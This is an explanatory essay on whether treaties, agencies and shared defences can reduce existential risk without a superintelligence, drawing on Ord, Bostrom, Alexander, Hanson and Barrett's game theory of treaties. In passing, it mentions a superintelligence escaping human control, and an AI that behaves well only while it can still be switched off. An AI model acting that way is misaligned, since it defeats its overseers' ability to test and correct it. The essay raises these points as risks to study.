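# Whether humanity can reduce existential risk by collective action without waiting for superintelligence

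## What does it mean to reduce existential risk, and who could do it?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what it could have become. Writers on the subject disagree about who could reduce these risks. Some think only an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could coordinate humanity well enough to do it. Others would rely on treaties, public agencies, professional norms and shared defences, and argue that these must work before any such AI exists.

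The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent dystopia. All three are permanent, unlike other disasters. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. By this standard, even a war that kills billions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors recover.

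Researchers often use "catastrophe" for events much smaller than an existential catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. The survey's examples of catastrophic outcomes were a million deaths, which is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, or a loss of $100 billion.

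Existential risks come from nature or from human activity. The natural ones include asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Ord infers from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries that the natural risk is less than 1 in 2,000 per century. If it were 1 in 100, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The argument is stronger for extinction than for collapse or dystopia. It hardly applies to man-made dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI, because they are at most about eighty years old.

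The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by whether they build up over time. Background risk, which he calls "state risk", is the risk humanity runs each year by staying in its present state. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is longer. A steady background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century and 39 percent over five centuries. Transition risk, or "step risk", is the one-off risk of moving to a new state, and launching a superintelligent AI is the standard example. Delay does not in itself raise or lower a transition risk, though people may use the time to make the move safer.

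Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small danger each day, and it adds up. Surgery carries a larger immediate danger but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of life. The background risk that humanity faces can also be man-made, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals, which continues every year that states keep them.

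### Published estimates

Ord estimates the existential risk from all causes over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He puts unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) gives no new numbers. In it, Ord judges that the climate risk has fallen and the nuclear risk has risen, and he sees no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

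Others have used different methods. Thorstad cites a guess by the astronomer Martin Rees and a poll at a 2008 Oxford conference. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) draws on a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about AI alone.

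| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe, any cause | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Rees, cited by Thorstad | Collapse of civilisation | By 2100 | 50% |
| Oxford conference, cited by Thorstad | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Specialists, Forecasting Research Institute | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% (median) |
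| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% (median) |
| AI researchers, cited by Kauk | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment through AI | No date given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

All of these estimates are personal degrees of belief, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against. Ord asks readers to treat his figures as the right order of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic.

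Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. Among the AI researchers, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 percent with far less spread. That agreement adds little evidence, since the models probably learned the published estimates in training.

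The wording of the question greatly affects the answers, at least among the public. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When researchers gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less exposed to this effect, which is plausible but was only a guess. Titotal thinks the numbers are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse than to inform, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same case about forecasts of extinction through AI.

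The estimates also differ on how some of the dangers rank. Ord rates engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times likelier than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord counted collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, which may explain some of the difference. Both rank AI above nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The superforecasters' 1 percent, the lowest figure in the table, is about twenty times Ord's ceiling for natural hazards over a full century. By the informed estimates, most of the danger is human-made, and people could in principle reduce it.

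### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought, so a program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. Many accounts of how one might arise rely on recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI that can improve its own design, the improved system builds a better one, and the process speeds up.

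No one had built a superintelligence by late 2026, although AI had overtaken people at some very hard intellectual work. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts that in September up to 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents, working together, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts across mathematics. Klainerman nonetheless doubts that human-level general AI is near, because today's systems still pursue objectives that people give them. Some researchers at the leading AI companies, however, believe that these companies are racing towards superintelligence and putting humanity's survival at stake.

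Much depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Its makers' intentions may differ from humanity's. MichaelA points out that a system might ignore its operators' wishes, or try to follow them and make a disastrous mistake. It might also faithfully serve a power-hungry operator, and a dictator with an obedient superintelligence could impose a permanent dystopia. It is unclear how many of these cases Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" covers.

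### Collective action and the singleton

Collective action is joint effort by people, organisations or states towards a result that none could achieve alone. It can take the form of treaties, such as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It can also work through agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded after 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in 2023. Professional norms are a looser form, in which members of a field hold one another to a rule whether or not the law requires it. Biologists could adopt a norm against making pathogens more transmissible, though Ord observes that such research has continued much as it did before Covid-19.

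Shared defences protect people while requiring little effort from them. Ord's examples are better air filtration in offices and schools, germicidal ultraviolet light, and metagenomic sequencing. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and can reveal a new pathogen before anyone shows symptoms. These defences work against many diseases, including new ones.

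Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, so each country or donor is tempted to leave the cost to others. As a result, the work can depend on very few funders. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45 percent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and experts had to leave the field when the foundation withdrew.

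One alternative to many squabbling institutions is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a sufficiently powerful machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it favour one another. A singleton could also hold as much internal variety as a liberal democracy does.

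So the number of authorities at the top is one matter and their nature is another. If all states joined a federation with real power over them, they would have created a singleton through collective action. If several rival companies each launched a superintelligence and none prevailed, the world would have superintelligent agents and no singleton. The contrast that matters here is between a superintelligent agent and human institutions, however united or divided those institutions may be. (A singleton of either kind has its own advantages and costs, chief among the costs that, as Bostrom puts it, all the eggs are in one basket.)

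### What "without waiting" can mean

Reducing existential risk without waiting for superintelligence can mean acting before it arrives. A superintelligence may be years or decades away, and until then people must prevent nuclear war, stop engineered pandemics and keep anyone from launching an unaligned system. Institutions would then have to keep working for a limited period, and the launch of a superintelligence would be one of the risks they manage.

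Reducing existential risk without waiting for superintelligence can also mean never building one. This demands much more of human institutions, which would have to stop anyone from building it and keep background risk low for as long as humanity lasts, unless the "time of perils" hypothesis is right and the danger falls to a very low level once humanity survives a limited period. A person can accept the need to act in the meantime and still reject permanent abstention. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building one eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

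The case for relying on superintelligence starts with the dangers of going without it. Bostrom expects background risk to grow as people invent other powerful technologies. He argues that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. He has also written that some coordination problems may be unsolvable as long as many independent agencies share the highest level of decision-making. The strongest version of the position goes further, holding that rival states and companies will never cooperate reliably enough and that only an agent far more capable than they are could make humanity safe.

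Defenders of collective action answer that people cannot leave the work to a superintelligence, because its arrival is itself among the gravest dangers. Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, by establishing international norms and then treaties and governance over decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race and avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. On this view, they have to coordinate before anyone builds a superintelligence, because competitors in a hurry might launch an unaligned one and humanity would then have no second attempt.

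## Why do some people think only a superintelligence can keep humanity safe?

People who think humanity needs a superintelligence to survive doubt that humans can manage existential risks themselves and believe that a superintelligence could. Their arguments are based on how competition works, the kinds of technology people may yet invent, the limits of human foresight, and the fragility of peace in the nuclear age.

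The argument seems to be uncommon, at least in public conversation. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The enlarged September 2026 version covers 493 episodes and contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic. Only five speakers, in six chains of reasoning, argued that advanced AI would solve other existential threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, while twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. The argument, as Truong and colleagues summarise it, also concludes only that AI is more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. That leaves open whether anything else could prevent it.

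### Competition that nobody can leave

The best-known argument from competition comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which rivals compete for one thing and can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once one rival does so, the others must follow or lose. Once all have made the sacrifice, they are about where they started relative to one another, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander names the pattern after Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children in return for victory in war.

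One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn its owner $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month and saves the owners $1,000 between them. If everyone runs a filter, everyone earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. He gains the same $299 however many others have already switched theirs off, so the owners switch off their filters one after another until they all earn nothing.

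In harsher competition, those who refuse to make the sacrifice die out. Alexander imagines rats on an island with no food to spare. Rats that spend time on art leave slightly fewer surviving young than rats that only forage, so after enough generations no rat makes art, even if none of them wanted this outcome. Arms races are similar. Every state would gain if all disarmed, but a state that disarms alone risks invasion.

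Alexander gives four reasons why such traps have not already destroyed everything people care about. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that rivals can waste some and still survive. Physical limits make some sacrifices useless; exhausted workers, for example, produce little. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, so competition often serves human values. Finally, people coordinate through laws, customs, professional guilds and schools, which set rules and punish those who break them.

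He expects technology to weaken all four. Once machines can do every job, companies no longer need to offer people decent work, and minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources. That leaves coordination, which he doubts will hold. The people who run institutions compete for votes, money and promotion and can fall into traps of their own, and a country that escapes these traps at home still has to compete with other countries. He concludes that only an authority above every competitor, a "Gardener" that optimises for human values, could protect those values permanently. A superintelligence might become one, because an AI that improved itself quickly enough would surpass all its rivals and could then stop anyone from competing with it. Without a Gardener, humanity might lose everything it values even if someone or something survived, which would also be an existential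 catastrophe.

Critics think he exaggerates the power of the traps. One critic solves the fish-farm problem with a conditional contract. Each owner promises to run a filter, but the promise takes effect only if all 1,000 sign. An owner does better by signing, since refusing leaves everyone with nothing. A court enforces the contract, and any fine above $299 a month makes cheating unprofitable. A stubborn owner could still refuse to sign until the other 999 paid him, and each would have reason to pay up to $700. The farms would still earn $700,000 together, but he could take nearly all of it, so the owners would also need a rule about who has the right to pollute.

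No court can make nuclear-armed states comply by fining them, so the contract can't be applied directly to the most serious dangers. But it does show that a solution may need little authority. The owners need one enforceable rule about filters, not someone in charge of everything on the lake. Alexander could answer that the judges have their own incentives and that the owners compete with those of other lakes. These are good reasons to expect flaws in the rule, but they don't show that it must fail.

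The same critic points out that most people are not purely selfish, that they usually deal with one another repeatedly, and that the predicted races to the bottom often don't happen. Studies found none in air pollution or environmental certification, although one found some evidence of a race in employment protection. The critic concedes, however, that nobody yet knows how to solve the problems posed by minds able to copy themselves and by a misaligned superintelligence. This is a large concession because Alexander's argument bears most directly on existential risk in those cases.

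The economist Robin Hanson disputes both the diagnosis and the remedy. In *Earth: A Status Report*, he observes that life on Earth has competed for some four billion years, and he judges that it has produced lives worth living. He also regards competition between the largest units as the only robust cure so far for societies that decay or destroy themselves. A single global system, whether run by an AI or a government, would have no rival to replace it if it went bad. He would gamble on an AI ruler only if he were quite sure that every alternative led to almost nothing of value, and he thinks humanity is nowhere near that position.

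The long record of life under competition is weak evidence about technologies that are a few decades old. Hanson and Alexander also disagree about what would count as a loss. Hanson accepts that competition will change what his descendants value, and expects them to eventually value reproduction for its own sake. Alexander thinks losing art, love and philosophy in that way would itself be the catastrophe. Someone who shares Hanson's tolerance for change has much less reason to want a Gardener.

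### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Competition erodes values gradually, but a single invention could do harm much faster. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

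The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
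- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

By "devastation" he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in global economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is far below that of an existential catastrophe. He chose it because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes to policing and government, and a disaster on that scale might. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophe, which evidence for the ordinary version does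 not establish.

His main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the excluded students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. If only one person in ten million wanted to cause such an explosion, that would be about 800 people in a world of eight billion.

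Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability and distinguishes it from three others. Human measures could address each of them, at least in principle.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Human measures that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Home biology kits that let people with basic training kill millions | Surveillance of likely attackers, control of materials and equipment |
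| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | A weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first | Arms control, stronger ways of settling international disputes |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little harm, and the total is devastating | A profitable process with disastrous side effects worldwide | Enforceable global limits or taxes |
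| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time | An experiment that sets off an unforeseen physical process | Independent review of risky research before it starts |

Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not think it means that civilisation is doomed. A period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence, and the world can become stable if people change the default condition enough to prevent a catastrophe.

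Nothing in the hypothesis requires a superintelligence. According to Bostrom, a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would take far greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance. States and international bodies already do both to some degree. He also describes measures that protect against a narrower set of dangers. Governments could require background checks in some biology laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine.

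Partial measures leave gaps. For general protection against Type-1 technologies, Bostrom thinks civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. Such a system would threaten freedom, and supporters of superintelligence can reasonably doubt that states would ever build it in time. But that doubt is a separate claim about politics, and Bostrom's hypothesis does not provide the evidence for it. The surveillance also might not require a superintelligence. Human police could not watch eight billion people, but much narrower software could recognise a forbidden purchase or procedure. Getting rival states to accept the system would be harder, and a superintelligence would face the same resistance unless it persuaded or overpowered them.

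### A guardian against every risk

Some people have tried to close the gap between the vulnerable world hypothesis and the need for superintelligence. They propose a "guardian AI", an aligned superintelligence with worldwide authority to protect humanity from all existential risks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond a certain level of technology, one accident or one malicious person could end civilisation.
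2. Nobody can learn from a mistake that ends civilisation, so people must remove every such risk before it materialises.
3. This requires complete forecasts of future dangers, defences that are ready before each danger appears, constant monitoring of the whole world, and enough power to intervene anywhere.
4. Human brains are too slow, too biased and too limited for this work, and so are organisations of humans.
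5. An aligned superintelligence could do it, and it could arrive before the other dangerous technologies, because AI is advancing faster than biotechnology or nanotechnology.
6. Humanity should therefore build an aligned superintelligence and give it the task.

People who hold this view reject one human alternative, a police force with greatly enhanced minds and bodies, because they expect dangerous technologies to arrive before the enhancements.

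The argument depends heavily on the demand that people remove every risk, but they can gain a great deal by reducing it. If existential risk stayed at 1 in 6 a century, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Institutions that cut the risk to 1 in 60 would raise that chance to about 85 percent. Under any constant risk, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, so safety over much longer periods requires the risk to keep falling. But it does not have to reach zero at once, and surviving ten centuries would give humanity time to improve its defences.

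People can also learn about existential risks from events short of extinction, such as a small outbreak, a laboratory accident or a false alarm. How much this helps depends on the danger. Truong and colleagues find the same disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second chance. LeCun's kind of argument is somewhat persuasive for engineered diseases, because most imaginable outbreaks would leave survivors who could prepare for the next. It is much less persuasive for a superintelligence that suddenly escapes human control.

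A demand for perfect safety would rule out a superintelligent guardian as well as human institutions. Launching a superintelligence is itself risky, and nobody can yet prove that such a system would be aligned. Even a well-meaning superintelligence might be unable to foresee everything, since some events depend on details that no one has measured. Supporters could instead argue only that a guardian would make humanity much safer than institutions would. That claim is more plausible, but defending it requires comparing two imperfect options, and pointing to the limits of the human brain is not enough.

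The claim that a guardian superintelligence would arrive before other dangerous technologies is also doubtful. AI has advanced quickly, but systems well short of superintelligence can speed up work in biology and help amateurs with tasks that once took an expert. Supporters of a guardian list this among the dangers. If AI speeds up the other technologies, they may arrive before a guardian does.

Supporters say a guardian would be safe only if researchers solve alignment and governments establish effective global governance of AI. The second condition requires much of the cooperation that supporters say humans cannot achieve. They reply, fairly, that it may be easier for a few governments and companies to cooperate once, over one technology, than for all of humanity to cooperate forever over every dangerous technology. But the guardian would then be a product of successful collective action,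 and people who can manage that much might also manage to control some of the other technologies.

### A way out of the nuclear age

Another argument starts from the danger of weapons that might destroy civilisation, which people have had since 1945. Financial crises, ecological damage and political disputes all make the use of these weapons more likely, because each can lead to a war that escalates. As long as the annual risk does not fall, a technical or political accident will happen sooner or later.

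On this account, there are two ways out. The first is for countries to become gradually more peaceful. Conquest is less profitable when wealth comes from skills and technology rather than land, and trade and contact between national elites give countries more to lose from war. This seemed to be working for about 25 years after the Cold War. Then Russia and China became more autocratic, Russia invaded Ukraine, and much of the progress was lost within a decade. Proponents conclude that human institutions make mistakes too often for a world with nuclear weapons. The second way out is an artificial general intelligence, an AI with at least human ability across most tasks. Proponents think it could design better political solutions than people can, predict their effects, and judge disputes without belonging to any nation or party. They argue that humanity should hurry to build it, even though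 that is a gamble, because humanity is already in mortal danger.

The conclusion depends on how large the risk from nuclear war is compared with the risk from unaligned AI. Ord estimates the nuclear risk at 1 in 1,000 per century and the AI risk at 1 in 10. If the nuclear risk stayed constant, it would take more than 10,000 years to add up to 1 in 10. The argument therefore works only if nuclear war is far more likely to end humanity than Ord believes, and a war whose survivors rebuilt would not count.

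A broader version of the argument is stronger. If Ord's risks are independent, his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 7 percent for everything other than unaligned AI. At that rate, the other dangers would take about 140 years to add up to the risk from AI. However, the calculation favours AI because it assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove all the other dangers immediately, that people would never reduce them on their own, and that the risk from AI is fixed. One reader who objected to the argument would accept an extra decade of nuclear risk in return for more time to work on alignment, and on Ord's figures that added risk is very small.

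Its supporters have another reason for fearing nuclear war more than AI. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. A civilisation that destroyed itself with nuclear weapons would leave no one to detect, while an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and might spread across the galaxy. Supporters take the lack of signs to suggest that nuclear war is the more common fate. But astronomers would also see no signs if there were hardly any civilisations in the first place. Hanson thinks a planet like Earth occurs only about once in a million galaxies. If so, the lack of signs is almost no evidence of what destroys civilisations.

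### Real institutions and ideal machines

These arguments tend to judge institutions by their worst failures but the AI by how it is supposed to behave. Alexander's Gardener has human values by definition. Supporters of the guardian stipulate that it must be aligned, and the AI that would end the nuclear age is assumed to have no selfish interests because it is not human. An institution would also do very well if it were assumed to have equally favorable properties. Alexander himself thinks a truly effective world government would quickly end international military build-ups.

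A fair comparison is between real institutions and a superintelligence built by real companies and governments. Those builders are in a multipolar trap of their own, because a company that takes longer over safety may lose to one that does not. Nor would the system be impartial just because it isn't human, since its makers choose what they train it to do. Alexander fears two endings, one in which a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal because people failed to direct it properly, and one in which copied minds compete endlessly. He argues that no outcome without a Gardener is good enough for long, but he does not claim that a good Gardener is likely. Some writers hope that a small group with a powerful AI could escape the trap through a "pivotal act", a single step that ends the race, but that group would still have to align its AI before anyone else launched an unaligned one.

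Alexander also considers human rulers who might be free from competition. He suggests that an absolute monarch has already won and so can take the whole system into account, though he admits that the result may be tyranny. Several readers objected that monarchs have never been in that position, because they depend on the loyalty of generals and officials. A superintelligence might not need such supporters, which would free it from their pressure but also remove one of the ordinary checks on a bad ruler.

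People who accept much of Alexander's diagnosis have proposed remedies that do not involve a superintelligence. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a conversation posted on the forum LessWrong, raises world government as an answer for those who do not expect an AI Gardener. The discussion also includes the point that competitive pressure gives people a reason to coordinate, and that this coordination, rather than the pressure itself, produces stability. A world government would be a singleton with many of the dangers of an AI singleton, though people could design it to share power and replace its leaders.

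Others prefer to start smaller, for example by experimenting with better voting systems and with governments that rely partly on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson recommends small trials of promising solutions in general, because a small success makes it easier to persuade others to join. Escaping some traps does not require everyone to move at once. Scientists who want stricter research methods can praise colleagues who are slightly more careful than average and criticise those who are less careful, which requires little sacrifice and gradually raises the standard.

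Such methods would be much too slow to stop someone about to release an engineered disease, and nobody can test human extinction on a small scale. But people can test inspection schemes, voting rules and ways of settling disputes on lesser problems before relying on them for the gravest ones. A superintelligence is harder to test this way, because a system that behaves well while people can still switch it off may behave differently once they can't.

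## When do people and states manage to act together against a shared danger?

Safety from extinction is a global public good, because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and countries that pay nothing are as safe as those that pay. Every government is therefore tempted to let others pay.

The economist Scott Barrett explains why acting together is harder between states than within them (in *Cross-Cutting Issues*, International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). A government can tax its citizens to pay for national defence and prosecute those who refuse. No authority can compel governments in this way, and they join treaties only if they wish. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members must find it in their own interest to keep it.

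The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives two more reasons to expect too little effort on safety. The people with the most to lose are mostly not yet born, so they cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance. Companies also profit from dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals. But the effort falls short even if future generations are ignored. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people who care only about those now alive should spend more than 8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. Other versions of the model give 1 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even 1 percent would be a very large sum.

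### Ten states and a shared bill

Suppose ten states can each pay 1 towards a common defence, and each payment gives every state, including the payer, a benefit of 0.3. If all ten pay, each receives 3 and ends up 2 better off. But a state gets back only 0.3 of its own payment, so it loses 0.7 by paying, whatever the others do. If the nine others pay, for example, it gains 2 by paying and 2.7 by not paying. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and it has the same structure as Alexander's fish farms. If every state follows its own interest, none of them pays, and each misses the gain of 2 it would have had if all had paid.

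Now suppose that every state also loses 20 unless at least eight of them pay. The table shows the result for one state, depending on whether it pays and how many others do.

| Others who pay | No threshold: it pays | No threshold: it does not | Threshold of eight: it pays | Threshold of eight: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −20.7 | −20 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | −18.9 | −18.2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | −17.9 |
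| 8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.7 |

When exactly seven others pay, the state's own payment prevents the disaster and leaves it 19.3 better off than if it hadn't paid. Selfish states can therefore keep an agreement among eight of them without outside enforcement. They can also get stuck in the disaster, because a single payment is wasted if nobody else pays, and they may quarrel over which two get to pay nothing. But these are coordination problems, since each state is willing to do its part if enough others do theirs, and talking helps to solve them. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concludes that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

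Without a threshold, states need a way to punish those that do not contribute. Barrett argues that a threat of punishment works only if the punishment is severe and the states threatening it would be better off carrying it out. These conditions are easier to meet in small groups. Suppose four of the ten states agree that all of them will stop contributing if any one does. Each member gains 0.2. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop, which gives the fourth a reason to stay. The same threat fails in a treaty of all ten. If one state left, the other nine would still gain 1.7 each by continuing and nothing if they all stopped, so the state that left could expect them to continue. A treaty with no other penalty would keep only four members, and the ten states would gain 8 in total instead of 20.

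Trade restrictions can be a better penalty, since states can restrict trade with one country and keep trading with each other. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good creates at best a coordination game, in which staying out becomes costly only after enough states have joined.

### What different dangers demand of a treaty

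Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. His table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces and applies to AI, lists the four types below and a fifth for common standards, such as those for measuring time. These standards need little enforcement because states want to match one another.

| Type | What determines the result | Dangers | What a treaty has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
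| Single best effort | The largest effort by one state or group of states | Asteroids, outbreaks that one state could stop at the source | Decide what to do and, if necessary, who pays |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any state | Unsecured nuclear material, drug-resistant disease, bioterrorism | Set minimum standards for everyone and help states that cannot meet them |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Climate change, damage to the ozone layer | Assign shares, help poorer states pay and deter free-riding |
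| Mutual restraint | States refraining from something | Use and spread of nuclear weapons, dangerous biological research | Define what states must not do and deter violations |

Collective action is usually easiest when a single best effort, made by one state, can protect everyone. If a defence costs 10 and is worth 12 to the richest state, that state will probably buy it, and everyone else will benefit. If the defence is worth only 4 to each of ten states, they have to share the cost, but they have good reason to. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, adds that leaders may still hold back in the hope that another capable country will pay.

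A weakest-link good can fail because of a single state, and that state may be unable rather than unwilling to help. Threats are useless against a government that cannot control its own territory, so other states have a selfish reason to give it money and support. Rules can also make joining the default, as in the constitution of the World Health Organization, under which health regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. Still, Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and too much on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because no country can rely on all the others to stop an attack.

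With total-effort goods, which depend on the sum of all countries' contributions, one country's contribution can cause others to do less. For example, when some countries make pollution expensive, polluting industries may move elsewhere. Mutual restraint costs no money, but each state may gain by doing what the others refrain from doing, and enforcement is difficult. Barrett's table lists treaties, norms and custom as ways to sustain restraint.

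Some dangers fit more than one type. Barrett counts bans on biotechnology research as mutual restraint, while Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* treats biological weapons research as a weakest-link problem, because a single country's programme could threaten everyone. Both are right, and together they describe the hardest case, in which every state has to hold back and one violation may be enough for disaster. Different parts of the AI problem also belong to different types. AI Impacts classes the technical work of making a superintelligence safe as a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt if there were no race. Preventing governments from seizing the benefits for themselves requires mutual restraint. That analysis assumes that governments lead AI development, but companies lead it now.

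Technology can move a danger from one type to another. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how civilisation can supply enough safety to keep up with its discoveries. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for almost anyone to do catastrophic damage, such as Bostrom's "easy nukes". Nobody knows of one today. If someone published one, safety would depend on the restraint of billions of people, which no treaty between governments could guarantee.

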